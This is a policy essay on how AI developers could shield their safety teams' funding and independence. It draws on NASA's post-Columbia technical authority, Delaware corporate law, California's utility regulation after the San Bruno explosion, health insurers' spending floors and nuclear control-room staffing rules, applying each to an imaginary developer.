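The closest public-sector example to a safety team comes from NASA. On February 1, 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven crew members. A piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. Engineers had sought pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not pursue them.

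The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported in August 2003 that the shuttle programme, which was under pressure to keep to its schedule, also paid for much of the safety work that was supposed to check it. The board recommended an independent technical engineering authority that would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every waiver (permission to fly without meeting a requirement). NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and the authority would have no responsibility for the programme's schedule or costs.

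NASA created such an authority under its chief engineer before shuttle flights resumed in July 2005. A new administrator, Michael Griffin, soon spread its powers among the engineering departments of NASA's field centres. This moved decisions closer to people who knew the hardware, but also closer to the programmes being checked. NASA's rules for managing programmes still require independent funding for the people who hold this technical authority.

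In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed the next shuttle launch because foam might damage the shuttle again. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, reasoning that the crew could shelter in the International Space Station if that happened. The flight went safely. The two officials' independence may have helped them object openly, but Griffin still made the decision.

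A developer could copy this arrangement without a legislature, because NASA headquarters is part of NASA. It could pay the people who test new models from a central budget instead of the product division's. This would stop the head of product from cutting their funding, but it would not protect them from the chief executive, who controls the central budget and, like Griffin, can overrule them.

### An appropriation and a corporate budget

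Suppose a legislature votes $400 million for a public AI safety laboratory, and Larkspur's directors approve the same amount for its safety team. Halfway through the year, the government wants to move $100 million from the laboratory to flood repairs, and Larkspur wants to move $100 million from its safety team to a product launch.

The minister has to find a law that permits the transfer or ask the legislature to pass one. Larkspur's chief executive can usually move the money the same day, unless the directors have reserved the decision. At the end of the year, a public auditor can report to the legislature on what happened to the laboratory's $400 million. Larkspur's published accounts will probably give a single figure for research and development, so readers won't be able to tell from it that the safety team lost money.

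| | Government | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Source of money | Taxes and borrowing | Customers, investors and lenders |
| Who authorises spending | The legislature | The board, or management with its permission |
| Legal force | A law that officials must obey | An internal plan that the company can change |
| Moving money during the year | Only as the law permits | Usually management's choice |
| Publicity | Public documents and debate | Mostly confidential |
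| Competition | Little or none | Rivals may spend less on safety |
| Remedy for breach | Audits, court orders and sometimes prosecution | Directors can discipline managers, but outsiders can rarely sue |

An appropriation is a law that lets a government spend a stated sum for a stated purpose. Under the US Constitution, nobody may take money from the Treasury without one. Federal officials who knowingly spend more than Congress appropriated can go to prison, though prosecutions are almost unheard of.

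A safety team needs a guarantee that it will get its money, which a limit on overspending would do little to provide. US law has come closer to such a guarantee since 1974. A president who wants to cancel an appropriation must ask Congress, and must release the money if Congress does not agree within 45 days of session. But this protection depends on someone being able to enforce it in time. In September 2025, a few days before the legal authority to spend about $4 billion of foreign aid ran out, the Supreme Court let the Trump administration continue withholding the money.

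A company can't simply adopt public budgeting rules, because it has competitors and, unlike a government, can't raise taxes when it runs short of money. A developer that spends more on safety may lose customers to one that spends less, whereas a court doesn't lose cases to another court with a smaller budget. If Larkspur's sales collapsed and its research budget fell from $10 billion to $5 billion, a safety budget fixed at $400 million would rise from 4 to 8 percent of that budget while the company was laying off researchers.

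A developer could handle that by protecting a percentage instead of a dollar amount, or by allowing an exception for emergencies. The trial judge in Manitoba accepted a temporary cut in judges' pay on the ground that the province faced an economic emergency, but required the province to repay the money afterwards. The Supreme Court of Canada later ruled against the province. A company could let its directors postpone safety spending in a financial crisis as long as it made up the difference within, say, two years. The definition of a crisis would have to be strict enough to exclude ordinary business pressures such as a product launch.

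### Can a company give up control of its budget?

Larkspur's directors might want to make the safety budget as secure as a judge's salary by signing a contract that requires an outside commission to approve any cut. If Larkspur is a Delaware corporation, as Anthropic is, that contract could conflict with state law. Under section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, a company is "managed by or under the direction of a board of directors" unless that law or the company's charter provides otherwise, so an ordinary contract does not count as an exception.

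The best-known test of this rule involved the investment bank Moelis & Company. The day before its shares began trading in 2014, the bank signed an agreement requiring its directors to get written approval from its founder, Ken Moelis, for 18 kinds of decision. These included the annual budget and any material change to it, appointing or removing senior officers, and borrowing more than $20 million.

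A shareholder sued in 2023. In *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company* (Laster, 2024), Delaware's Court of Chancery held that the approval requirements, taken together, violated section 141(a) because the directors could manage the bank only as far as the founder allowed.

The bank had replied that the founder held only vetoes, so the directors kept their powers. Laster answered that with 18 vetoes, the directors would be like managers who propose options to a board, with the founder acting as the board. A commission that could veto any safety budget would have some of the same power. But Laster considered only all 18 vetoes together and left open whether a shorter list would be lawful. Approving one part of a budget gives much less power than approving nearly everything a company does, so Larkspur's contract might well have survived even under this ruling.

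The bank's broader defence was that every contract limits what directors can do. A lender, for example, may forbid a borrower to pay dividends. Laster accepted that such commercial contracts are lawful but treated agreements about how a company governs itself differently. According to Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Court of Chancery Imposes Limits on Internal Governance Arrangements*, the factors he considered included whether the other party has a role inside the company and whether the contract supports a real commercial exchange. Troutman Pepper (2024) adds that governance agreements tend to last indefinitely and someone enforcing one usually seeks a court order rather than money.

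By these tests, Larkspur's contract would be a mixed case. The commission would be an outsider, which makes the contract look less like internal governance. But Larkspur and the commission would have no commercial deal, and the commission would want its approval right to last. Larkspur would face less legal risk if a bank required it to maintain safety spending as a condition of a loan. The bank would care mainly about repayment, though, and might waive the condition in exchange for a higher interest rate.

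#### The 2024 amendment

Delaware's legislature changed the law within five months of the Moelis ruling. Section 122(18) of the state's *General Corporation Law* took effect on August 1, 2024. It lets a company sign a contract with current or prospective stockholders that restricts the company's actions or requires it to get approval from "1 or more persons or bodies" before it acts.

The company must make the contract with a stockholder or someone about to become one, but the holders of the approval right apparently don't have to own stock. Larkspur could therefore sell one share to a charitable foundation and promise the foundation not to cut safety spending without the commission's consent. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust already holds a special share, so it might be able to sign such a contract itself. The contract could not contradict the company's charter or include anything that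 Delaware law would forbid in a charter.

The amendment gives the foundation the remedies available under ordinary contract law, usually money for the loss caused by a broken promise. If Larkspur cut the safety budget by half, the owner of a single share would lose almost nothing and might even make a small profit. The contract would therefore have to let the foundation ask for an order restoring the budget.

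#### Later decisions

The Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's ruling on January 20, 2026, but did not decide whether he was right about section 141(a). Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss (2026) explain in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement* that the court held the founder's rights voidable rather than void, because the bank could lawfully have put them in its charter. A court can refuse to hear a late challenge to a voidable agreement, and the shareholder had waited nine years.

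This helps a company that wants its commitment to safety to last. If Larkspur disclosed its contract before it sold shares to the public, investors who thought the contract unlawful would need to sue promptly. The court used a three-year limit as its guide, according to Saul Ewing's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Key Corporate Governance Ruling*. Investors might still challenge a particular use of the veto later.

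Since then, the Court of Chancery has read the amendment broadly in disputes about where a case should be heard. In April 2026, it treated an employment agreement with Masimo's founder and former chief executive as a stockholder agreement, because he was a controlling stockholder and the agreement concerned control of the company, and it sent the case to California. Mondaq's *Court of Chancery Enforces Non-Delaware Choice of Forum in Corporate Governance Contract* notes that the court did not rule on the substance of Masimo's claim. So directors who give away part of their authority under the amendment may still have to defend that choice as consistent with their duties.

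Duane Morris' *Arbitrating Internal Affairs Disputes* (2026) describes two more decisions. In *Mayya v. Lee*, on July 27, the court refused to apply the amendment to a lawsuit begun before it took effect. Nine days later, in a case about Iridium Industries, the court applied the amendment to a 1998 stockholder agreement and paused the lawsuit so the dispute could go to arbitration, a private alternative to a trial. It did so even though the claims involved the board's authority under section 141(a).

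Arbitration is usually quicker and cheaper than a lawsuit, and a safety team that has just lost its chips needs a quick decision. But arbitration is normally confidential. If Larkspur cut the safety budget and the foundation took it to arbitration, the public might never learn of the cut or the outcome of the dispute, and one of the main advantages of a public budget would be lost.

### Promises and statutes

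Delaware law therefore gives a developer several ways to bind itself. They differ mainly in whose agreement the company needs to escape.

| How the safety budget is protected | Who can remove the protection |
|---|---|
| A promise by management | Management |
| A board resolution | A majority of the directors |
| A contract with a stockholder | The company and that stockholder together |
| A clause in the charter | The directors and a majority of the shareholders' votes |
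| A statute | The legislature |

A charter clause is the strongest commitment a company can make by itself. Laster cites a 1966 case in which the Delaware Supreme Court upheld a clause that let a company's general counsel break deadlocks between its directors. Laster also notes that directors who already have authority to issue preferred stock could create a single "golden share" with special voting rights, and its terms would automatically become part of the charter. Larkspur could give such a share to its outside commission. If the share's terms required the holder's consent to any change in them, the directors and ordinary shareholders could not remove the protection on their own.

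Even then, the people who make a voluntary commitment choose what it covers and when to make it. A developer that wants to spend little on safety will not create a golden share to stop itself. The companies that create one will mostly be those that need it least at the time. It may still be worthwhile, because a careful company can later get a new chief executive or run short of money.

A statute doesn't need the company's consent. In 2002, Congress gave audit committees control over outside auditors' pay at every listed company, including those whose managers preferred the old arrangement. A similar federal law about safety teams would override Section 141(a), which is state corporation law. A statute can also cover a developer's rivals, unlike a contract between Larkspur and a foundation. OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general falls between a statute and a private contract,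 because the company signed it but a public official monitors its compliance.

Congress can also change funding protections that it has written into law. In 2010, it created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which protects borrowers and other customers of financial companies. To insulate the bureau from yearly budget fights, Congress let it draw money from the Federal Reserve, up to 12 percent of a measure of the Reserve's operating expenses. In 2025, a majority in Congress that wanted a smaller bureau lowered the limit to 6.5 percent.

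### Borrowing from independent agencies

Caputo's remedies for OpenAI's safety procedures are board approval of appointments, protection from removal and separate funding. He modelled them on the protections that American law gives agencies such as the Federal Reserve. Board approval is easy to copy because a board can quickly pass a resolution requiring its approval of anyone the chief executive picks to lead the safety team.

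Longer terms would also work at AI developers. When Caputo wrote in October 2024, the members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group changed every year, which left them little time to gain experience. A four-year term would let a member follow several models from early tests to release. The 14-year terms of Federal Reserve governors would be too long for an industry that changes every few months.

Protection from removal works less well in a company. The law traditionally lets a president dismiss the leaders of an independent agency only for a good reason, such as misconduct. A company can promise its head of safety the same protection, but if it breaks the promise, a court will normally award her money instead of returning her to her job.

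She also couldn't easily use the 2024 amendment, which covers contracts with stockholders acting as stockholders, to get a stronger right. She probably owns some shares, but the Masimo decision relied on the executive's control of the company, which she wouldn't have. Under another part of the same section, any contract that empowers an officer to act for the company is subject to section 141(a).

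The separate fund is possible but expensive. Larkspur's 30 testers who advise on releases cost $1.6 million each, or $48 million a year before compute. If a fund could safely pay out 4 percent of its value each year, Larkspur would have to give it $1.2 billion to employ them indefinitely. Supporting all of Larkspur's dedicated safety work, at $400 million a year, would take $10 billion, which equals a year's research budget. Larkspur would also have to put the money in a trust that its directors could not dissolve and that did not hold mostly Larkspur shares.

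The Federal Reserve can fund itself from the interest on its securities, but a safety team has no such income. The company could more easily afford a trust for the testers alone than one for the whole team, and the testers need it most because their findings can stop a sale.

Other advantages of independent agencies depend on a legislature. An agency can fine a company that hides information from it and can apply the same rules to all the company's competitors. Larkspur's safety team can't fine the product division, and it has no authority over Larkspur's rivals. Caputo acknowledges that some outside regulation would be necessary even if developers adopted his scheme.

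He also expects more independent safety teams to slow decisions and use resources that could have gone to beneficial products. American courts have become more sympathetic to this sort of objection, and Caputo notes that the trend since the Supreme Court's 2020 decision in *Seila Law v. CFPB* has been against agencies that restrict the president's control of the executive branch. He thinks the case for independence is stronger at a developer than in government, because the executive branch is at least supposed to serve the public, while a company also has to make a profit.

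That difference makes it harder for a board to take the legislature's place, as Caputo's scheme requires. Voters elect Congress and the president separately, so Congress may want to protect an agency that the president dislikes. Shareholders who want the company to grow usually choose a developer's directors. Anthropic's trust is closer to a separately elected legislature because its trustees have no financial stake in the company, but voters cannot remove them.

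## What happened when outsiders set companies' safety spending and pay

Legislatures and regulators already partly set some private companies' safety spending, staffing and pay. California approves how much its gas and electricity utilities collect for safety work, and rewards utilities whose executive pay structures it has approved. US health insurers must spend a minimum share of their premiums on care. Nuclear power plants must keep a minimum number of licensed operators on every shift. Similar arrangements could apply to Larkspur, the imaginary AI developer with a $10 billion research budget, but some would suit it much better than others.

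### How California pays for pipeline safety

A gas utility usually has no competitor, because a second set of pipes under every street would be wasteful. In return for this monopoly, the utility may charge only what a regulator allows. In California, that regulator is the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). Every few years, each large utility asks the CPUC for the revenue it needs to run and maintain its network, in a proceeding called a general rate case. Other parties examine the utility's proposals and contest spending they find unnecessary, according to a CPUC staff report. The commission then decides which programmes to approve and how much money to allow for them.

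The utility may collect that money from customers, but it does not always have to spend it as planned. Under ordinary rates, if the commission allows $450 million for pipeline maintenance and the utility spends $400 million, the utility keeps the $50 million difference, at least until the next rate case. The commission can prevent this with a one-way balancing account, which returns unspent money to customers.

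| The utility spends | Ordinary rates | One-way balancing account |
|---|---|---|
| $400 million | Shareholders gain $50 million | Customers get $50 million back |
| $450 million | No gain or loss | No gain or loss |
| $480 million | Shareholders lose $30 million | Shareholders lose $30 million |

Shareholders pay for overspending in both cases, although the utility may have a legal duty to overspend. The CPUC Division of Ratepayer Advocates' *DRA Report on the Pipeline Safety Enhancement Plan* (2012) quotes a commission decision stating that another utility, Southern California Edison, must make the investments and repairs needed for safe service even if they cost more than forecast.

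The commission knew that a utility might leave safety money unspent. In 1992, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which serves much of northern and central California, asked for money to replace old gas pipes. The division that represents customers objected that PG&E had not spent all the money it was allowed earlier. The commission granted the full request anyway, adding only its "fervent hope" that the company would use all of it for the pipes. In 2007 the commission was firmer about money for replacing local distribution pipes, and warned that if PG&E did not spend all of it on that programme, the company would have to explain why and might not be allowed to recover some costs from customers.

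### What PG&E did with the money

On September 9, 2010, a PG&E gas transmission pipeline exploded in San Bruno, near San Francisco. The explosion and fire killed eight people and destroyed 38 homes. PG&E took 95 minutes to shut off the gas. Federal investigators blamed a badly welded section of pipe from 1956 and an inspection programme that had failed to find it.

The commission's enforcement staff hired Overland Consulting to compare PG&E's spending on gas transmission with what the commission had authorised. According to the staff's *Opening Brief of the Consumer Protection and Safety Division* (2013), Overland's expert concluded that PG&E had underspent by $156.5 million from 1997 to 2010. PG&E's own expert concluded that it had overspent by $304 million.

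The experts largely agreed on how much PG&E had spent but disagreed on how much the commission had authorised. PG&E's gas transmission rates came mostly from negotiated settlements that did not list separate amounts for maintenance or new pipes, so each expert had to estimate them. PG&E's capital spending (on long-lived items such as pipes) was about $610 million from 2008 to 2010, but estimates of the authorised amount depended heavily on the method used.

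| Basis for the estimate | Amount authorised | PG&E's actual spending |
|---|---|---|
| PG&E's expert, from settlement revenue | $335 million | $275 million over |
| PG&E's own budgets | $616 million | A few million dollars under |
| The staff's expert, from PG&E's forecasts | $662 million | $52 million under |

The judge in the case accepted neither expert's total. Wetzell (2015), in *Modified Presiding Officer's Decision Regarding Alleged Violations*, a draft the commission had not yet voted on, concluded that the experts' methods could not show whether PG&E had overspent or underspent, except for 2004. The commission had stated the amounts for that year explicitly, and the experts largely agreed that PG&E had spent about $70 million too little. That figure included other work as well as safety, because PG&E's accounts did not list safety spending separately.

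PG&E's staffing and inspection records were much more informative:

- From 1998 to 2010, the number of unionised maintenance workers in the gas transmission business fell from a peak of 302 to 220.
- PG&E replaced 25 miles of transmission pipeline from 2000 to 2010. Its earlier replacement programme would have required 165.
- From 2005 to 2008, PG&E inspected an average of 125 miles a year with devices that travel inside the pipe. In 2009 and 2010 the average was 26 miles, although its engineers strongly preferred this method for high-pressure lines.
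- In 2010, PG&E decided to put off all pipeline projects that no code or contract required until 2011 or later.

Wetzell wrote that such facts "leave no question" that executives had decided to cut pipeline safety spending over several years. PG&E's expert had not disputed this part of the evidence, saying he had not been asked to address it. The evidence does not prove that a bigger budget would have prevented the explosion, because even a well-funded inspection programme might have missed the bad weld.

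Both experts found that PG&E's gas transmission business had brought in over $400 million more than it needed to earn the 11.2 percent return on shareholders' money that the commission allowed. About a third of that surplus would have covered the entire shortfall that Overland calculated. A later audit found that between 1999 and 2010 PG&E had also not spent $50 million meant for its smaller distribution lines. Claims Journal (2013) reported that PG&E disputed some of the findings and said it had recently spent more on system improvements than it had received for them.

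In April 2015, the commission imposed a $1.6 billion penalty, which shareholders had to pay. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California regulators fine PG&E a record $1.6 billion in San Bruno blast* (2015), $850 million of it had to be spent on improving the gas transmission system. The commission thus told a private company how much to spend on safety, but it did so more than four years after the explosion.

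The regulator also had problems. Federal investigators criticised government oversight as well as PG&E. In 2014, PG&E disclosed that its executives had privately lobbied commission officials over which judge would hear a gas rate case. San Bruno's mayor praised the size of the penalty but complained that the commission had not set up the independent panel his city wanted.

The commission has since monitored safety spending more closely. Its staff now report on how each large utility spent the safety funding from its previous rate case. Utility Dive reports that when the commission raised PG&E's gas transmission revenue for 2015 to $908 million, it promised to use enforceable orders and compliance reports to make sure PG&E allocated the money as ordered.

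Something like a one-way balancing account could work at Larkspur. The company has no captive customers to repay, but a rule could require it to give any unspent safety money to outside researchers. Management then couldn't save money by refusing the safety team's requests. However, the team might waste some of its budget in December to avoid losing it. The rule would also need to cover compute as well as cash.

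### A safety certificate that depends on executive pay

Fires started by PG&E's power lines in 2017 and 2018 killed dozens of people and drove the company into bankruptcy. In 2019 California passed AB 1054, which created a Wildfire Fund to help utilities pay claims from fires their equipment causes. The law also created a safety certificate that makes such fires less expensive for a utility's shareholders.

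After a fire, the CPUC decides whether the utility acted reasonably. If the utility did not, it may have to repay the fund. The *Certificate (Formerly Safety Certification) FAQ* from Energy Safety, the state office that issues the certificates, explains that the commission presumes a utility with a certificate acted reasonably unless someone shows otherwise. The amount such a utility may have to repay is also limited. Nossaman's *Landmark Legislation Creates New Wildfire Fund* notes that a utility loses this limit if it has no valid certificate or consciously disregarded other people's safety.

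Suppose a fire costs the fund $8 billion, the commission finds that the utility acted unreasonably, and the limit is $4 billion. Without a certificate, the utility would owe another $4 billion. If the chance of this is 1 percent each year, the limit alone is worth $40 million a year to the utility, which is probably enough for its board to change a bonus plan.

A certificate has seven conditions, and Energy Safety (2023) says that an approved executive pay structure satisfies two of them. Section 8389 of the California Public Utilities Code requires the structure to:

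- make safety a priority and include incentive pay that depends on measurable, enforceable results;
- strictly limit guaranteed cash, so that most of an executive's pay depends on performance;
- tie a significant part of pay to the company's long-term performance and value, and hold or defer that part for at least three years.

The structure may also tie all of an executive's incentive pay to safety and cancel it if the utility causes a catastrophic fire that kills someone. By comparison, only a few percent of Boeing's executive bonuses depended on product safety.

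Energy Safety, the state regulator, approved the pay structures of PG&E, Southern California Edison, San Diego Gas & Electric and Bear Valley Electric Service, but it does not set or approve anyone's salary. A certificate lasts a year, and the law provides no way to revoke one. It confirms that the utility completed the required steps but does not establish that its network is safe.

There is little evidence on whether the pay conditions made the utilities safer. Southern California Edison had received its latest certificate less than a month before the Eaton fire killed at least 18 people near Los Angeles in January 2025. The US government has sued the company, alleging that its equipment started the fire. One fire doesn't show that the pay conditions failed, since they may have prevented others. Any improvement would also be hard to attribute to them, because only a handful of companies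 are involved, fires depend heavily on the weather, and the utilities have also cleared trees, buried lines and installed settings that cut the power quickly when something touches a wire.

AB 1054 resembles the pay rules that an outside body might impose on Larkspur, but it covers executives rather than the testers who advise on a model's release. It gives executives a reason to care about safety and lets the company pay them largely in shares. It would be better to pay testers in cash. Larkspur could need both rules, since a tester's honest warning does little good if the chief executive would lose a bonus by acting on it.

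California gets utilities to accept its conditions by limiting what their shareholders may owe after a fire. That reward is harder to copy for AI, because developers already bear too little of the harm they might cause, and a similar limit would reduce their share further. A legislature could instead require developers to have their pay structure approved before they train their next large model.

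### The 80 percent rule in health insurance

Since 2011, US health insurers have had to spend at least 80 percent of premiums, after some taxes and fees, on medical claims and improving the quality of care. The minimum is 85 percent for policies sold to large employers. Congress set these minimums to limit what customers paid for administration and profit. An insurer that spends less must refund the difference to its customers. Insurers paid about $1.1 billion in refunds for the first year.

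A rule like this can reward higher costs. Suppose an insurer pays $1 billion in claims and spends $200 million on administration. Under the 80 percent rule, it can keep at most $1.25 billion in premiums.

| Claims | Most it can keep in premiums | Left after claims | Profit after administration |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 million | $1,250 million | $250 million | $50 million |
| $1,100 million | $1,375 million | $275 million | $75 million |

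If claims rise by 10 percent and the insurer can raise premiums to match, its profit rises by half. So it has less reason to bargain with an expensive hospital, because a lower bill would also reduce the profit it is allowed to keep.

Competition may stop an insurer from raising its premiums, but the rule can still increase its costs. Suppose another insurer collects $1 billion in premiums and pays $750 million in claims. It has to refund $50 million or pay $50 million more in claims. Since it loses the money either way, it might as well please doctors and hospitals by paying them more.

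Cicala, Lieber and Marone (2019), in *Regulating Markups in US Health Insurance*, compared insurers that had been below the minimum before the rule with insurers that already met it, looking at how each group's claims and premiums changed when the rule began. If the rule caused the changes, costs should have changed more at insurers that had been further below the minimum, because they had to change more to comply.

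The study found that claims rose nearly one-for-one with an insurer's distance below the minimum. They rose 7 percent for individual policies and 2 percent for group policies, while premiums did not change. Other parts of the same health reform also affected claims around that time, but they would explain this pattern only if they had raised costs most at the insurers furthest below the minimum.

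The rule's supporters hoped it would lower premiums. It did not, but it did move money into medical claims, the kind of shift that supporters of a spending floor for AI safety would want. However, claims are measured in dollars, so a 7 percent increase could mean more treatment or just higher prices for the same treatment.

The first of the two incentives would not affect Larkspur much, because a floor on its safety spending would not limit its profit, so more expensive safety work would not let it earn more. The second incentive would affect it, because once Larkspur has to spend the money anyway, it has little reason to spend it well. If it owned its data centres, it could charge its safety team $4 an hour for chips that used to cost the team $2. Its reported spending on safety compute would rise from $240 million to $480 million without any extra experiments. Insurers that own clinics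 can do something similar, because payments to their own doctors count as claims. For compute, a regulator could largely prevent this by counting hours of chip time instead of dollars.

Insurance regulators have also had to decide which spending counts, even though a medical bill is much easier to recognise than safety research. Federal rules count programmes that keep patients from returning to hospital as quality improvement, but exclude marketing and most work to prevent fraud. In 2022 the government tightened the rules because some insurers had counted overheads, or had paid doctors bonuses unrelated to quality that reduced the refunds the insurers owed. For several years, insurers could count 0.8 percent of premiums as quality spending without tracking what they spent, until a federal court struck down that option in 2021.

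### Counting operators in a nuclear control room

US nuclear regulation sets minimum staffing rather than minimum spending. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set a minimum number of licensed operators for each shift. A plant with one running reactor needs at least two operators and two senior operators, who can direct the others. An operator or senior operator must be at the controls at all times, and a senior operator must be in the control room.

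A plant must fill four licensed positions for all 168 hours of the week, which takes about 17 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and training. Management cannot save money by leaving a position empty at night or on weekends.

The rule works because it is clear who counts towards the minimum. An operator must pass a written examination and a practical test for a particular plant, and must keep training and passing tests during the six-year licence. The tasks are also well known. Operators follow written procedures and practise emergencies in a simulator that copies their own control room. An inspector can compare the shift records with the list of licence holders in an afternoon, and a plant cannot meet the minimum by giving unlicensed staff a new job title.

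A staffing minimum cannot make operators pay attention. In March 1987, the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that its control room operators had been sleeping on duty. The plant stayed closed for about two years. The NRC's power to close the plant gave its owner a strong financial reason to keep operators awake. It is hard to measure how many accidents the staffing minimum has prevented, because every plant has to meet it.

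The right number of operators also changes with technology. The NRC wrote its table for large reactors, and it did not fit a NuScale design in which operators run up to 12 small reactors from one control room. In 2021 the NRC accepted a crew of three after reviewing the design and operators' performance in a simulator. The review was practical because NuScale could specify the operators' tasks in advance.

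A minimum number of alignment researchers would be much less meaningful. If a regulator told Larkspur to employ 200, Larkspur could transfer in 100 engineers who had never worked on alignment, because the field has no licence. An examination would not solve this, because researchers disagree about which methods work, and the examiners would have to guess which knowledge will matter in two years.

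One kind of safety work at AI developers does resemble work in a control room. At OpenAI, for example, staff have to respond quickly when the monitoring system flags suspicious behaviour. A regulator could require two trained people to be on duty whenever a developer runs its most capable models, with authority to stop the models. Covering two positions around the clock takes about ten people, which would cost Larkspur $16 million a year at its usual $1.6 million per person. The regulator could test these staff on simulated incidents, as the NRC tests reactor operators, and send an inspector at night to check that both positions were staffed.

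### Monopolies, competitors and changing methods

A utility can usually pass the cost of safety on to customers who cannot leave. One with five million customers can raise $100 million a year by charging each of them an extra $20. An AI developer that raised its prices to pay for safety could lose customers to a rival that did not.

| | Gas or electric utility | Health insurer | AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
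| Who pays for more safety or care | Mostly customers, through approved rates | Customers and shareholders | Shareholders, unless customers accept higher prices |
| Can customers leave? | Rarely | Yes, for another insurer under the same rule | Yes, sometimes for a developer in another country |
| What an outsider can count | Miles of pipe, leaks, inspections | Medical bills | Staff and chip time, but seldom what they achieve |
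| What the outsider can withhold | Revenue | Excess premiums | Little, unless it can block training or release |

Outside rules are possible in competitive industries. Health insurers compete, and many nuclear plants sell their electricity in competitive markets, yet both have had to meet national minimums for years. A minimum hurts a company much less when its rivals have to meet it too, but a shared minimum is easier to arrange for insurers in one country than for AI developers in several.

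A monopoly also does not guarantee that the company will spend the money on safety. PG&E had captive customers, approved revenue and a surplus, and it still cut inspections. Shareholders kept what it saved between rate cases, and the commission had not clearly recorded what the approved money was for. An AI developer under pressure from its rivals would have even more reason to cut. Whoever approves its safety budget should therefore record the amount for each purpose and require separate accounts from the start.

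The slow pace of rate cases is a bigger obstacle, because AI safety plans can change within months, while a pipe that needs replacing this year will still need replacing in three years. If a commission had approved a three-year safety budget for OpenAI in July 2023, based on the company's plans then, the budget would have protected the Superalignment team's compute until July 2026, more than two years after OpenAI closed the team. But it would probably have included nothing for the much more extensive monitoring that OpenAI introduced in August 2026, and management would have needed permission or extra money to build it.

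A commission could deal with this by guaranteeing an amount of compute for several years and letting the safety team's leaders change the projects. The California Public Utilities Commission gave PG&E similar freedom in a 2004 decision, later quoted by its Consumer Protection and Safety Division. It let the company spend its approved revenue "as it sees fit", but warned that this did not authorise deferring maintenance. The warning was meaningful because it was clear what maintaining a pipeline involved, and investigators could later count the miles that PG&E had not replaced. If Larkspur's safety team changed projects every few months, an inspector could count the chips it had used but would struggle to tell which important work it had put off.
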